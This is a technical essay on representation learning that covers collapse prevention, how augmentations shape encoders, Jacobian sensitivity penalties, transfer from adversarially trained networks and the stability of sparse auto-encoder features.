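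Without a decoder, however, the encoder can collapse, giving every image the same code. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) proves that such a constant encoder brings the squared distance between the codes of different views to zero, even if the network must also predict the codes of masked patches. Contrastive methods push the codes of different images apart, so a constant encoder no longer minimises the loss. But the paper argues that this push doesn't strengthen as the codes become more alike, so it may not stop them from gradually collapsing into a few dimensions.

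Collapse may begin only after a period of successful learning. In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) trained an image encoder and a label encoder to give each image the same code as its class label. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, training accuracy rose quickly and then declined, while the loss kept falling because the codes of different labels were moving closer together. In the paper's simplified model, this happens only if some examples can't be matched consistently to their class. Many methods prevent collapse with a stop-gradient, which treats one of the two codes as a fixed target during each update. A stop-gradient and a small extra layer together kept the label codes apart in the MNIST experiment.

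Other methods add an explicit term against collapse. Barlow Twins rewards correlation between the two views in each component and discourages correlation between different components. VICReg keeps the variance of each component above a threshold and pushes the covariances between components towards zero. A constant code fails to provide the correlation between views that Barlow Twins rewards or to meet VICReg's variance threshold, because its components have no variance.

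These terms control only variances and correlations. Suppose the first code component is a standard Gaussian number and the second is the same number multiplied by a random sign. The two components are uncorrelated and have variance 1, but all the codes lie on two crossing lines.

### LeJEPA

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, therefore constrain the whole distribution of the codes. Their method pushes it towards an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same variance in every direction. The loss is

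(1 − λ) × (distance between views) + λ × (distance from the Gaussian).

The distance between views is the mean squared difference between each view's code and the average code of the larger views of the same image. The distance from the Gaussian, which they call SIGReg, takes four steps:

1. Draw random directions in the code space, 256 by default. Each training step uses new ones.
2. Project the N codes in the batch onto each direction, which gives N numbers z₁, …, z_N per direction.
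3. Average e^(itzⱼ) over these numbers, where i is the imaginary unit, for 17 values of t between −5 and 5. For a standard Gaussian, this average should be e^(−t²/2).
4. Square the differences, give more weight to small t, integrate over t and average over the directions.

The averages in the third step are values of the characteristic function, which determines a distribution. A constant code clearly fails the test. If every code is zero, the average at t = 2 is 1, while the Gaussian value is 0.14. The code on two crossing lines also fails, because half of its points project to zero along the diagonal. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution that has the right projections in all directions is the right distribution. The method can test only some directions at each step, but drawing new ones covers many more during training.

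Balestriero and LeCun chose the isotropic Gaussian because the encoder has to serve unknown tasks. For example, one two-component code might have variances of 1 and 1, and another might have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. If a linear predictor uses ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, with a penalty of 0.1 per example, it recovers a fraction v/(v + 0.1) of an effect along a direction of variance v. This fraction is 0.91 in every direction for the code with equal variances. For the other code, it is 0.95 along the direction with variance 1.9 but only 0.5 along the direction with variance 0.1.

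The even code is thus slightly worse for tasks that depend on the strong direction and much better for tasks that depend on the weak one. Balestriero and LeCun prove that for every uneven code, there is a task on which ridge regression is more biased than it is with the even code. For nearest-neighbour and kernel predictors, they show that the isotropic Gaussian minimises a measure of the bias among distributions with the same total variance.

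They also prove that, without a ridge penalty, the coefficients vary more from sample to sample when the code is uneven. In the example, their total variance is about five times as large. This extra variance does not worsen predictions on new examples, because ordinary least squares makes the same predictions after any invertible rescaling of the code. The larger coefficients only compensate for the uneven code's smaller scale.

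A linear classifier on the frozen codes of a large LeJEPA model reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet. LeJEPA also worked on more than 60 architectures without the stop-gradients and slowly updated copies of the encoder that similar methods use. On galaxy images, encoders trained on such images outperformed much larger-scale models trained on natural photographs. General-purpose features may not suit an unusual domain, although the comparison doesn't show whether the wrong invariances caused the gap.

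The theorems support spreading variance evenly across the code, but they don't specify what information the code should contain, which depends largely on the views.

### What an augmentation keeps and removes

The four-axis example shows how the views determine which axis the encoder keeps. Let each view be the input plus independent noise, with noise variance n on an axis of variance v. Suppose the encoder produces one number, and the term against collapse fixes its variance at 1. If the code follows a single axis, the expected squared distance between the codes of two views is 2n/(v + n). Minimising this distance therefore selects the axis that the augmentation disturbs least relative to the axis's own variance.

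With noise of variance 0.01 on every axis, the code follows the axis of variance 4. But if the noise variances are 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.0001, the distance is 1 for each of the first three axes and 0.02 for the weakest, so the code follows the weakest axis. It then keeps only the label, which the encoder penalty had erased. If the augmentation disturbs the weakest axis instead, the code loses the label again.

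An augmentation can therefore help one task and harm another. Training on recoloured images helps a model recognise cars of any colour, but makes it harder to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Turning images upside down is harmless for photographs of galaxies but not for digits, because it turns a 6 into a 9.

Experiments by Giakoumoglou and colleagues with a small image transformer support the same conclusion. Leaving out the alignment of views reduced classification accuracy by 13.4 percentage points. Alignment alone wasn't enough either, because it compared averages over all of an image's patches and so gave no training signal about their positions. Without a second task of predicting masked patches, the codes did worse at patch retrieval, which tests for spatial information.

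Well-chosen augmentations also reduced the excessive invariance of robust classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits slightly during adversarial training, and the resulting networks agreed with people more often about edited digits. When the training had used large pixel changes, the networks still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

### Joint embedding compared with reconstruction

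Augmentations can also guide a reconstruction method, but they have to overcome its bias toward large variations. Suppose that a denoising auto-encoder with a one-number code is trained to reconstruct the clean input from the same noisy views. Keeping an axis with variance v and noise variance n lowers its error by v²/(v + n). With the noise variances 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.0001, this reduction is 2 for the strongest axis and 0.0099 for the weakest, so the auto-encoder keeps the strongest. It would keep the weakest axis over the strongest only if the noise variance on the strongest were above about 1,600, whereas the joint-embedding method does so once that variance exceeds 0.04.

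In an earlier paper, *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features for Perception* (2024), Balestriero and LeCun measured a similar conflict in real photographs. They trained classifiers on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, using only some of the images' principal components. The classifiers reached 45% test accuracy with the leading components, which explained 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the trailing components, which explained only 20%. A network trained to reconstruct pixels learns the leading components first, although they are less useful for classification. Balestriero and LeCun also proved that masking can reduce this mismatch but adding Gaussian noise does not, which is consistent with the advantage of masking that Medina Moreira and colleagues found.

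Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) derived exact solutions for simplified versions of both approaches in *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction*. More data alone does not bring either approach to the best possible result, because the augmentations also have to disturb the irrelevant features to at least some degree. When those features are large, joint embedding can reach that result with a weaker match between them and the augmentations than reconstruction needs, as in the four-axis example.

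Reconstruction still has an advantage when nobody knows which changes are irrelevant. It keeps large variations in the input without requiring a choice of augmentations, and the decoder prevents the representation from collapsing completely.

### Penalties on chosen directions

A designer can also apply the Jacobian penalty only to selected directions. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, do this for classifiers that rely on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Their method, SITAR, trains a variational auto-encoder together with a classifier that uses its code. It adds more noise to the code components that correlate more strongly with the label. The classifier has to predict the right label and give nearly the same output with and without the noise.

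When the noise is small, this amounts to a curvature term plus a penalty on the classifier's squared sensitivity to each component, weighted by that component's squared correlation. A component with a correlation of 0.72 therefore gets about 50 times the weight of one with a correlation of 0.1.

Pal and colleagues tested SITAR on coloured digits, where the task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a classifier that identified every digit correctly by shape would score 75%. In one experiment, the colour matched the label in 90% of the training images, and the test images reversed this relationship. An ordinary classifier scored 27.3% on the test images, and SITAR scored 71.5%. Adding equally strong noise to all components brought no improvement, so the gain came from choosing the directions of the noise.

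SITAR's choice of which changes to ignore assumes that the features most correlated with the label are shortcuts. When colour carried no information, SITAR scored 68.8% on ordinary test images, while the usual training scored 74.4%. SITAR also needs a code that separates the shortcut from other features. When the variational auto-encoder mixed them, SITAR did no better than the usual training.

SITAR leaves the shortcut in the code and makes only the classifier insensitive to it. An earlier method, Chroma-VAE, is designed to keep the shortcut out of part of the code and classifies by nearest neighbours in that part. Pal and colleagues found that most of its robustness disappeared when they replaced nearest neighbours with logistic regression or a small neural network. The shortcut was still present in that part at a smaller scale, and a classifier with adjustable weights could magnify it.

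*Twincher* uses a physical model to decide which input changes the code should ignore. In one application, the aim is to find the position and orientation of an industrial object from a depth image, and a renderer can compute the image for any pose. The derivatives of the rendered image with respect to the pose give the directions in which the image changes as the object moves or rotates. Training penalises the code's sensitivity to all directions perpendicular to these, and other loss terms keep the code sensitive to the pose.

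On real depth images, a standard iterative search for the pose converged from a fixed starting point for every view tested when it compared codes, but failed for up to half of the views when it compared the images directly. This comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the training also gives each pose its own code and keeps the code from folding back on itself.

The network is invertible, so the variation that the pose code ignores goes into the remaining outputs. If a later task depends on whether the object has a dent, those outputs still contain that information.

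## Whether lower sensitivity means better features

Total sensitivity, which adds up the response to input changes in all directions, closely tracked test error in the experiments that introduced the contractive auto-encoder. Later researchers have found similar correlations in much larger sets of networks. These results are surprising because, if the changes worth ignoring depend on the task, a measure that includes every direction should be a poor guide to the quality of features.

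### The correlation of 2011

Rifai and colleagues remarked that encoders with smaller Jacobian norms led to lower test errors. On MNIST, ranking the six models by norm gives the same order as ranking them by error, except that the masking denoiser and the auto-encoder with weight decay swap places. On CIFAR-bw, the two rankings of the five models are identical. If the rankings were random, agreement at least this close would have a probability of 1 in 120 on each data set.

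The norm predicts how the models rank by error much better than it predicts the size of the differences in their errors. On CIFAR-bw, the two denoising auto-encoders have norms within 2% of each other, but their errors are 5.8 percentage points apart. The auto-encoder with weight decay has seven times the norm of the Gaussian denoiser, but its error is only 0.2 points higher.

Rifai and colleagues also tuned every regulariser by validation error, so the correlation compares different kinds of auto-encoder at their best settings. It doesn't show how making a given auto-encoder less sensitive would affect its error. The supervised stage also changed the encoders after the researchers had measured their norms, so the errors came from altered networks.

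The norm also depends on the scale of the code. Tied weights kept these auto-encoders from just shrinking their codes, but two sigmoid codes can still differ in how much of the range from 0 to 1 they use. A lower norm may mean that a code responds less to irrelevant changes, or only that it varies less overall.

### Thousands of classifiers

Larger studies have mostly measured the sensitivity of whole classifiers rather than of their features. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained thousands of fully connected networks on four image datasets. They varied the width, depth, activation function, optimiser, learning rate and batch size, with up to 65 layers and up to 65,536 units per layer. For most comparisons, they kept only networks that classified essentially every training image correctly, including 2,160 on CIFAR-10. Differences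 in test accuracy therefore couldn't come from a failure to fit the training data.

Their measure was the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the predicted class probabilities, averaged over test images. On every data set, networks with smaller norms tended to have a smaller generalisation gap (the difference between training and test accuracy).

Novak and colleagues also trained pairs of networks that differed in a single choice. Four choices each lowered both the gap and the norm: using true labels instead of random ones, adding shifted copies of the images, updating the weights on small batches, and using ReLUs. Random labels raise the norm because a network that memorises them has to separate similar images with different labels, which requires steep slopes. The result for ReLUs is more surprising, because they were compared with an activation function that saturates, and saturation is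 how the contractive auto-encoder reached its low norm.

Ordinary classifiers were also least sensitive to input changes near their training data. When Novak and colleagues moved the input along an ellipse through three training digits, the Jacobian norm dropped sharply near each digit and rose in between. It stayed roughly constant along random ellipses far from any data. Rifai and colleagues had found a similar pattern in contractive encoders, but these classifiers had no contractive penalty.

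The Jacobian norm of the predicted probabilities partly reflects the network's confidence. With two classes, the derivative of the predicted probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the network is undecided and 0.0099 when it is 99% sure, whether or not it is right. So the networks misclassified most of the test images with the largest norms, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. The Jacobian of the raw class scores, which lacks this factor, predicted test performance less well.

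*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extended the correlation to convolutional networks and found that sensitivity predicts the test loss even before training. Sensitivity can therefore help choose an architecture without training every candidate. The finding also suggests that part of the correlation reflects differences between architectures that exist before a network has learned any features.

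Penalising sensitivity during training directly tests whether making a network less sensitive improves it, which a correlation across networks can't show. The effects are small. In the 960 experiments by Martnishn, penalising the gradient of the loss with respect to the input raised average accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points. The layer-wise contractive penalty added 0.2 points on clean data and 0.8 points on noisy data, including data with corrupted inputs or labels.

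Supervised training can make features insensitive to most directions without such a penalty. *Neural Expansion* (2026) examines the Jacobian of the last hidden layer in networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 input values. Typically, only 10 to 15 singular values were clearly above zero. At any one point, the scores for ten classes can respond to at most ten independent input directions, so these features seem to retain little more than the labels require. *Neural Expansion* links this selectivity to success on new images of the same classes, but the same features might ignore information needed for a task with different labels.

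### Transfer from adversarially trained networks

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested how well less sensitive features work on new tasks. They used adversarial training, which trains the network on the highest-loss image within a distance ε of each original. A larger ε makes the network insensitive to larger changes. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 pixel values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. At ε = 3, an attack spread evenly over the image changes every value by about two of 256 brightness levels.

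They trained networks on ImageNet, froze the features, and trained a new linear classifier on each of twelve other data sets. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on some of these data sets. The first row gives its accuracy on ImageNet itself.

| Data set | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.8 | 74.8 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 62.8 | 56.1 |
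| CIFAR-10 | 79.6 | 85.4 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 94.8 | 94.2 |
| Aircraft models | 37.3 | 38.8 | 41.6 | 41.8 | 39.3 | 37.7 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 89.0 | 90.5 | 91.0 | 91.1 | 87.4 | 84.4 |
| Car models | 44.5 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 40.3 | 36.3 |
| Pet breeds | 90.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 87.8 | 82.5 | 76.7 |
| Textures | 68.1 | 68.2 | 65.2 | 64.0 | 59.6 | 57.7 |

Robust features can thus transfer better even though the network does worse on its original task. But the ε at which the gain turns into a loss depends on the data set. It is below 0.5 for pets and textures and between 1 and 3 for cars and Caltech-101, while CIFAR-10 showed no loss within the tested range. The robust ResNet-50 did better than the ordinary one on eight of the twelve data sets at ε = 0.1, on five at ε = 1 and on three at ε = 5.

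Salman and colleagues conclude that robust networks match or beat ordinary ones. This is true if one chooses the best ε and architecture for each data set. With those choices, the best robust network beat the best ordinary one by 14 points on CIFAR-10, but by less than 0.2 points on pets and textures.

They suggest that the best ε depends on how fine the relevant details are. Suppose a label depends on a single pixel, which is 0 for one class and δ for the other. A network trained to ignore all changes up to ε can't use that pixel if δ is smaller than ε. The same thing happened to the label on the weakest axis in the linear example.

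To test the idea, Salman and colleagues shrank all the images to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again, which removed the fine details. With these images, the best ε for ResNet-50 was 3 on nine of the twelve data sets. Training at ε = 3 had lowered accuracy on the pets data set by eight points at full resolution, but here it raised accuracy from 54.0% to 69.4%. They acknowledge that resolution is only a crude stand-in for the size of the relevant details, but the change is large and in the predicted direction.

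Other results make robustness a less certain explanation. A ResNet-50 with four times the usual width improved from 79.8% to 89.9% on CIFAR-10 when ε rose from 0 to 0.01. An attack of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by less than a hundredth of one brightness level. The three smaller networks changed by about 2.5 points or less, so the jump may come from another difference between the training runs. Networks trained to ignore texture transferred less well than adversarially trained ones on every data set compared, so the kind of insensitivity also matters.

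The advantage shrinks if training on the new task can change the features. When Salman and colleagues retrained the whole network on CIFAR-10, the best robust network's lead fell from 14 points to one.

*The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2024) gives a theoretical reason why less sensitive features might transfer well. Geometric complexity is the average squared Frobenius norm of a network's Jacobian. The theory connects a low value to neural collapse, in which the codes of each class gather tightly around their average. If this also happens for new classes, a classifier can separate them more easily. In experiments, known methods of lowering the geometric complexity of pretrained features improved later training on new tasks. But the theory requires the original and new data to be compatible, and a task that depends on details missing from the features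 may not meet that condition.

### How evenly an encoder responds

*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* compares encoders by how evenly they divide their sensitivity among directions. Its measure is the effective rank of the Jacobian,

(Σᵢ σᵢ)² / Σᵢ σᵢ²,

where the σᵢ are its singular values. For singular values of 1 and 0.2, the effective rank is 1.4, and for two equal values it is 2. Rescaling the code doesn't change it.

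The study tested whether 26 pretrained image encoders represent which shape is where. For each image, the test selected the candidate whose code was most similar to the image's code. The selection was correct if that candidate had the same shapes in the same positions. The candidates used different colours from the original image, and wrong candidates could contain the right shapes in the wrong places.

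Effective rank correlated with accuracy at 0.69, while three measures of how evenly the codes themselves spread over the code space correlated with it at only 0.02 to 0.11. Codes can fill their space evenly and still hardly move when two shapes are swapped. The comparison did not include LeJEPA, which aims for an even spread, but the results give a reason to doubt that such a spread is enough for tasks that depend on arrangement.

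The result also conflicts with how Rifai and colleagues interpreted singular values in 2011. They took a steep spectrum, with few large singular values, as a sign that the contractive auto-encoder had captured the data manifold. In the newer study, encoders with flatter spectra did better. The tasks may explain the difference, since people can often name an object without knowing how everything in the picture is arranged.

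A high effective rank doesn't by itself make features good. On noise images, the 26 architectures had an average effective rank of 30.9 with random weights and 18.4 after training, where the method used allows a maximum of 32. Training lowered the rank of every architecture, so learning normally concentrates sensitivity somewhat. Two masked auto-encoders had effective ranks of 25.5 and 27.9 on natural images but were only 22% and 18% accurate on the matching task.

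The correlation also depends heavily on three encoders that share the ResNet-50 architecture and had the highest effective ranks and accuracies. Without them, it falls to about 0.46. Only five encoders exceeded the 25% accuracy expected from random guessing, so many of the differences are between encoders that fail the task.

A second test used natural images and 13 versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Effective rank again had a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy on captions that differed in objects, attributes or relations. The correlation held after controlling for architecture and ImageNet accuracy. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* still cautions against using effective rank as a universal measure of quality, and accepts that the spread of the codes is informative for tasks such as classification and retrieval.

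### Sparse auto-encoders on language models

Researchers use sparse auto-encoders to split the activations of language models into features that people can interpret, such as one that is active in text about a particular subject. Ideally, such a feature stays active when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. This also requires insensitivity, but to edits of the text rather than to infinitesimal changes.

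*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states the assumption behind many such tests, which is that small edits usually change a text's meaning only slightly and so should change its concept representation only slightly. But an edit as small as adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and a good code should respond to it.

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested 27 pretrained sparse auto-encoders on 1,000 English prompts with six kinds of change, including punctuation edits, irrelevant context and a new format around the prompt. The text being examined stayed the same. Over four levels of intensity, the median rank correlation between the strength of an edit and the size of the shift in the features was 0.95 for punctuation, 0.74 for irrelevant context and 0.50 for format. Random instability wouldn't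 produce this pattern, so the features may partly represent punctuation and context, even if their labels mention only a subject.

A sparse auto-encoder's selection rule can add instability. A TopK sparse auto-encoder keeps only the k highest-scoring features for each input and sets the others to zero. If k is 2 and three features score 0.90, 0.51 and 0.50, raising the third score to 0.52 turns the second feature off and the third on. The Jacobian may not reveal this instability, because the code may vary smoothly on either side of the cut-off and jump only when two scores cross. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) uses paraphrases to study such failures, and examines whether a signal based on this cut-off can predict which features will fail.

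The language model itself can also cause a feature to disappear. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares prompts with more specific versions and examines features that were active for the original prompt but inactive on the noun in the specific version. In the middle layers of GPT-2 Small and the Gemma models, typically 50% to 80% of these features had been active earlier in the model's processing, compared with about 40% across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The model may have replaced a general representation with a more specific one, in which case the sparse auto-encoder correctly reflected the change.

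An unstable feature has limited uses, but it isn't necessarily meaningless. If a feature switches off when a text is paraphrased, it can't reliably find every text on a subject, but it may still accurately describe what the model represents at that moment. Finding the cause of the instability would require comparing the change in the sparse code with the change in the language model's activations. Stability doesn't show that a feature is useful either, since a feature that is active for every text is perfectly stable.

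### Measures that account for scale and direction

Dividing the squared Jacobian norm by the total variance of the code removes the dependence on scale, so multiplying an encoder by 0.001 leaves its ratio unchanged. In the four-axis linear example, copying the input gives a ratio of 4/5.26 = 0.76, and the encoder penalty gives 1.95/4.65 = 0.42. But even with scale removed, a lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean better features. The lowest possible ratio, 0.25, comes from a code that keeps only the strongest axis, which is useless if the label depends on another one.

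Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, also took direction into account. They measured how strongly image classifiers respond to smooth deformations, which slightly bend or stretch a picture. This response alone did not correlate strongly with test error. They then divided the response to deformations by the response to generic changes, giving a ratio that doesn't depend on the scale of the output.

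The ratio was around 1 in untrained networks and fell by several powers of ten as the best architectures were trained. Across 15 architectures on CIFAR-10, the test error was about 0.2 times the square root of the ratio, so a ratio of 0.25 corresponds to an error of about 10%, and a ratio of 0.01 to about 2%.

A slightly deformed photograph usually still looks like a photograph, so small deformations stay close to the data manifold, while most generic changes leave it. A good classifier is therefore relatively insensitive along these directions, but an auto-encoder has to stay sensitive along them. Comparing sensitivity along and across the manifold is informative for both networks, but which result is better depends on what the code is for.

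### Preserving distances or the identity

A penalty can also aim for a particular amount of sensitivity instead of as little as possible. *On Geometry Regularization in Autoencoder Reduced-Order Models with Latent Neural ODE Dynamics*, for example, uses a penalty that encourages the decoder to preserve lengths. Its auto-encoder compresses simulated states of a substance that spreads, flows and reacts, and another network then predicts how the code changes over time.

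As intended, the penalty reduced the factor by which the decoder magnified small changes, from 3.4 to 1.0. But predictions over the longest period were worse than without a penalty, with a mean relative error 0.028 higher and a maximum 0.036 higher. The auto-encoders had similar reconstruction errors, so poorer reconstruction doesn't explain the difference.

The prediction error within the code also rose, from about 1.2 to 4.1. Like the Jacobian norm, this error depends on the code's scale, and multiplying each value by its decoder's magnification gives about 3.9 and 4.1. The errors in the decoded predictions are better evidence that the penalty did harm. For the one equation tested, a smoother decoder made the code harder to use. Requiring perpendicular columns of length one in only the decoder's first layer improved the predictions slightly.

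Bauer and Müller (2025), in *Noise & Pattern*, instead pull the Jacobian of the reconstruction towards the identity matrix. Their auto-encoder looks for defects in photographs of industrial products. For each normal image x, training creates a damaged version x̂ with artificial defects, then adds the same Gaussian noise ε to the damaged input and the clean target. The loss is

‖r(x̂ + ε) − (x + ε)‖².

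Adding the same small noise, of variance σ², to both the input and the target adds the penalty σ²‖J_r(x̂) − I‖² to the reconstruction loss, and a curvature term that becomes negligible as the reconstruction improves. Ordinary denoising adds noise only to the input, which pulls the Jacobian towards zero and can blur fine detail.

Without artificial defects, the new target would not prevent copying, because the loss on one axis of the linear example, (v + n)(1 − s)², is smallest when the network keeps everything (s = 1). The network has to be trained with defects to learn what to remove, and with noise to learn to preserve small variations elsewhere. Subtracting the reconstruction from the photograph then reveals the defect. On MVTec AD, a standard collection of product photographs, the method scored 99.9 for recognising defective images and 99.4 for locating the defects, on a scale where 50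 is chance and 100 is perfect. Bauer and Müller found that preserving the noise improved both detection and localisation.
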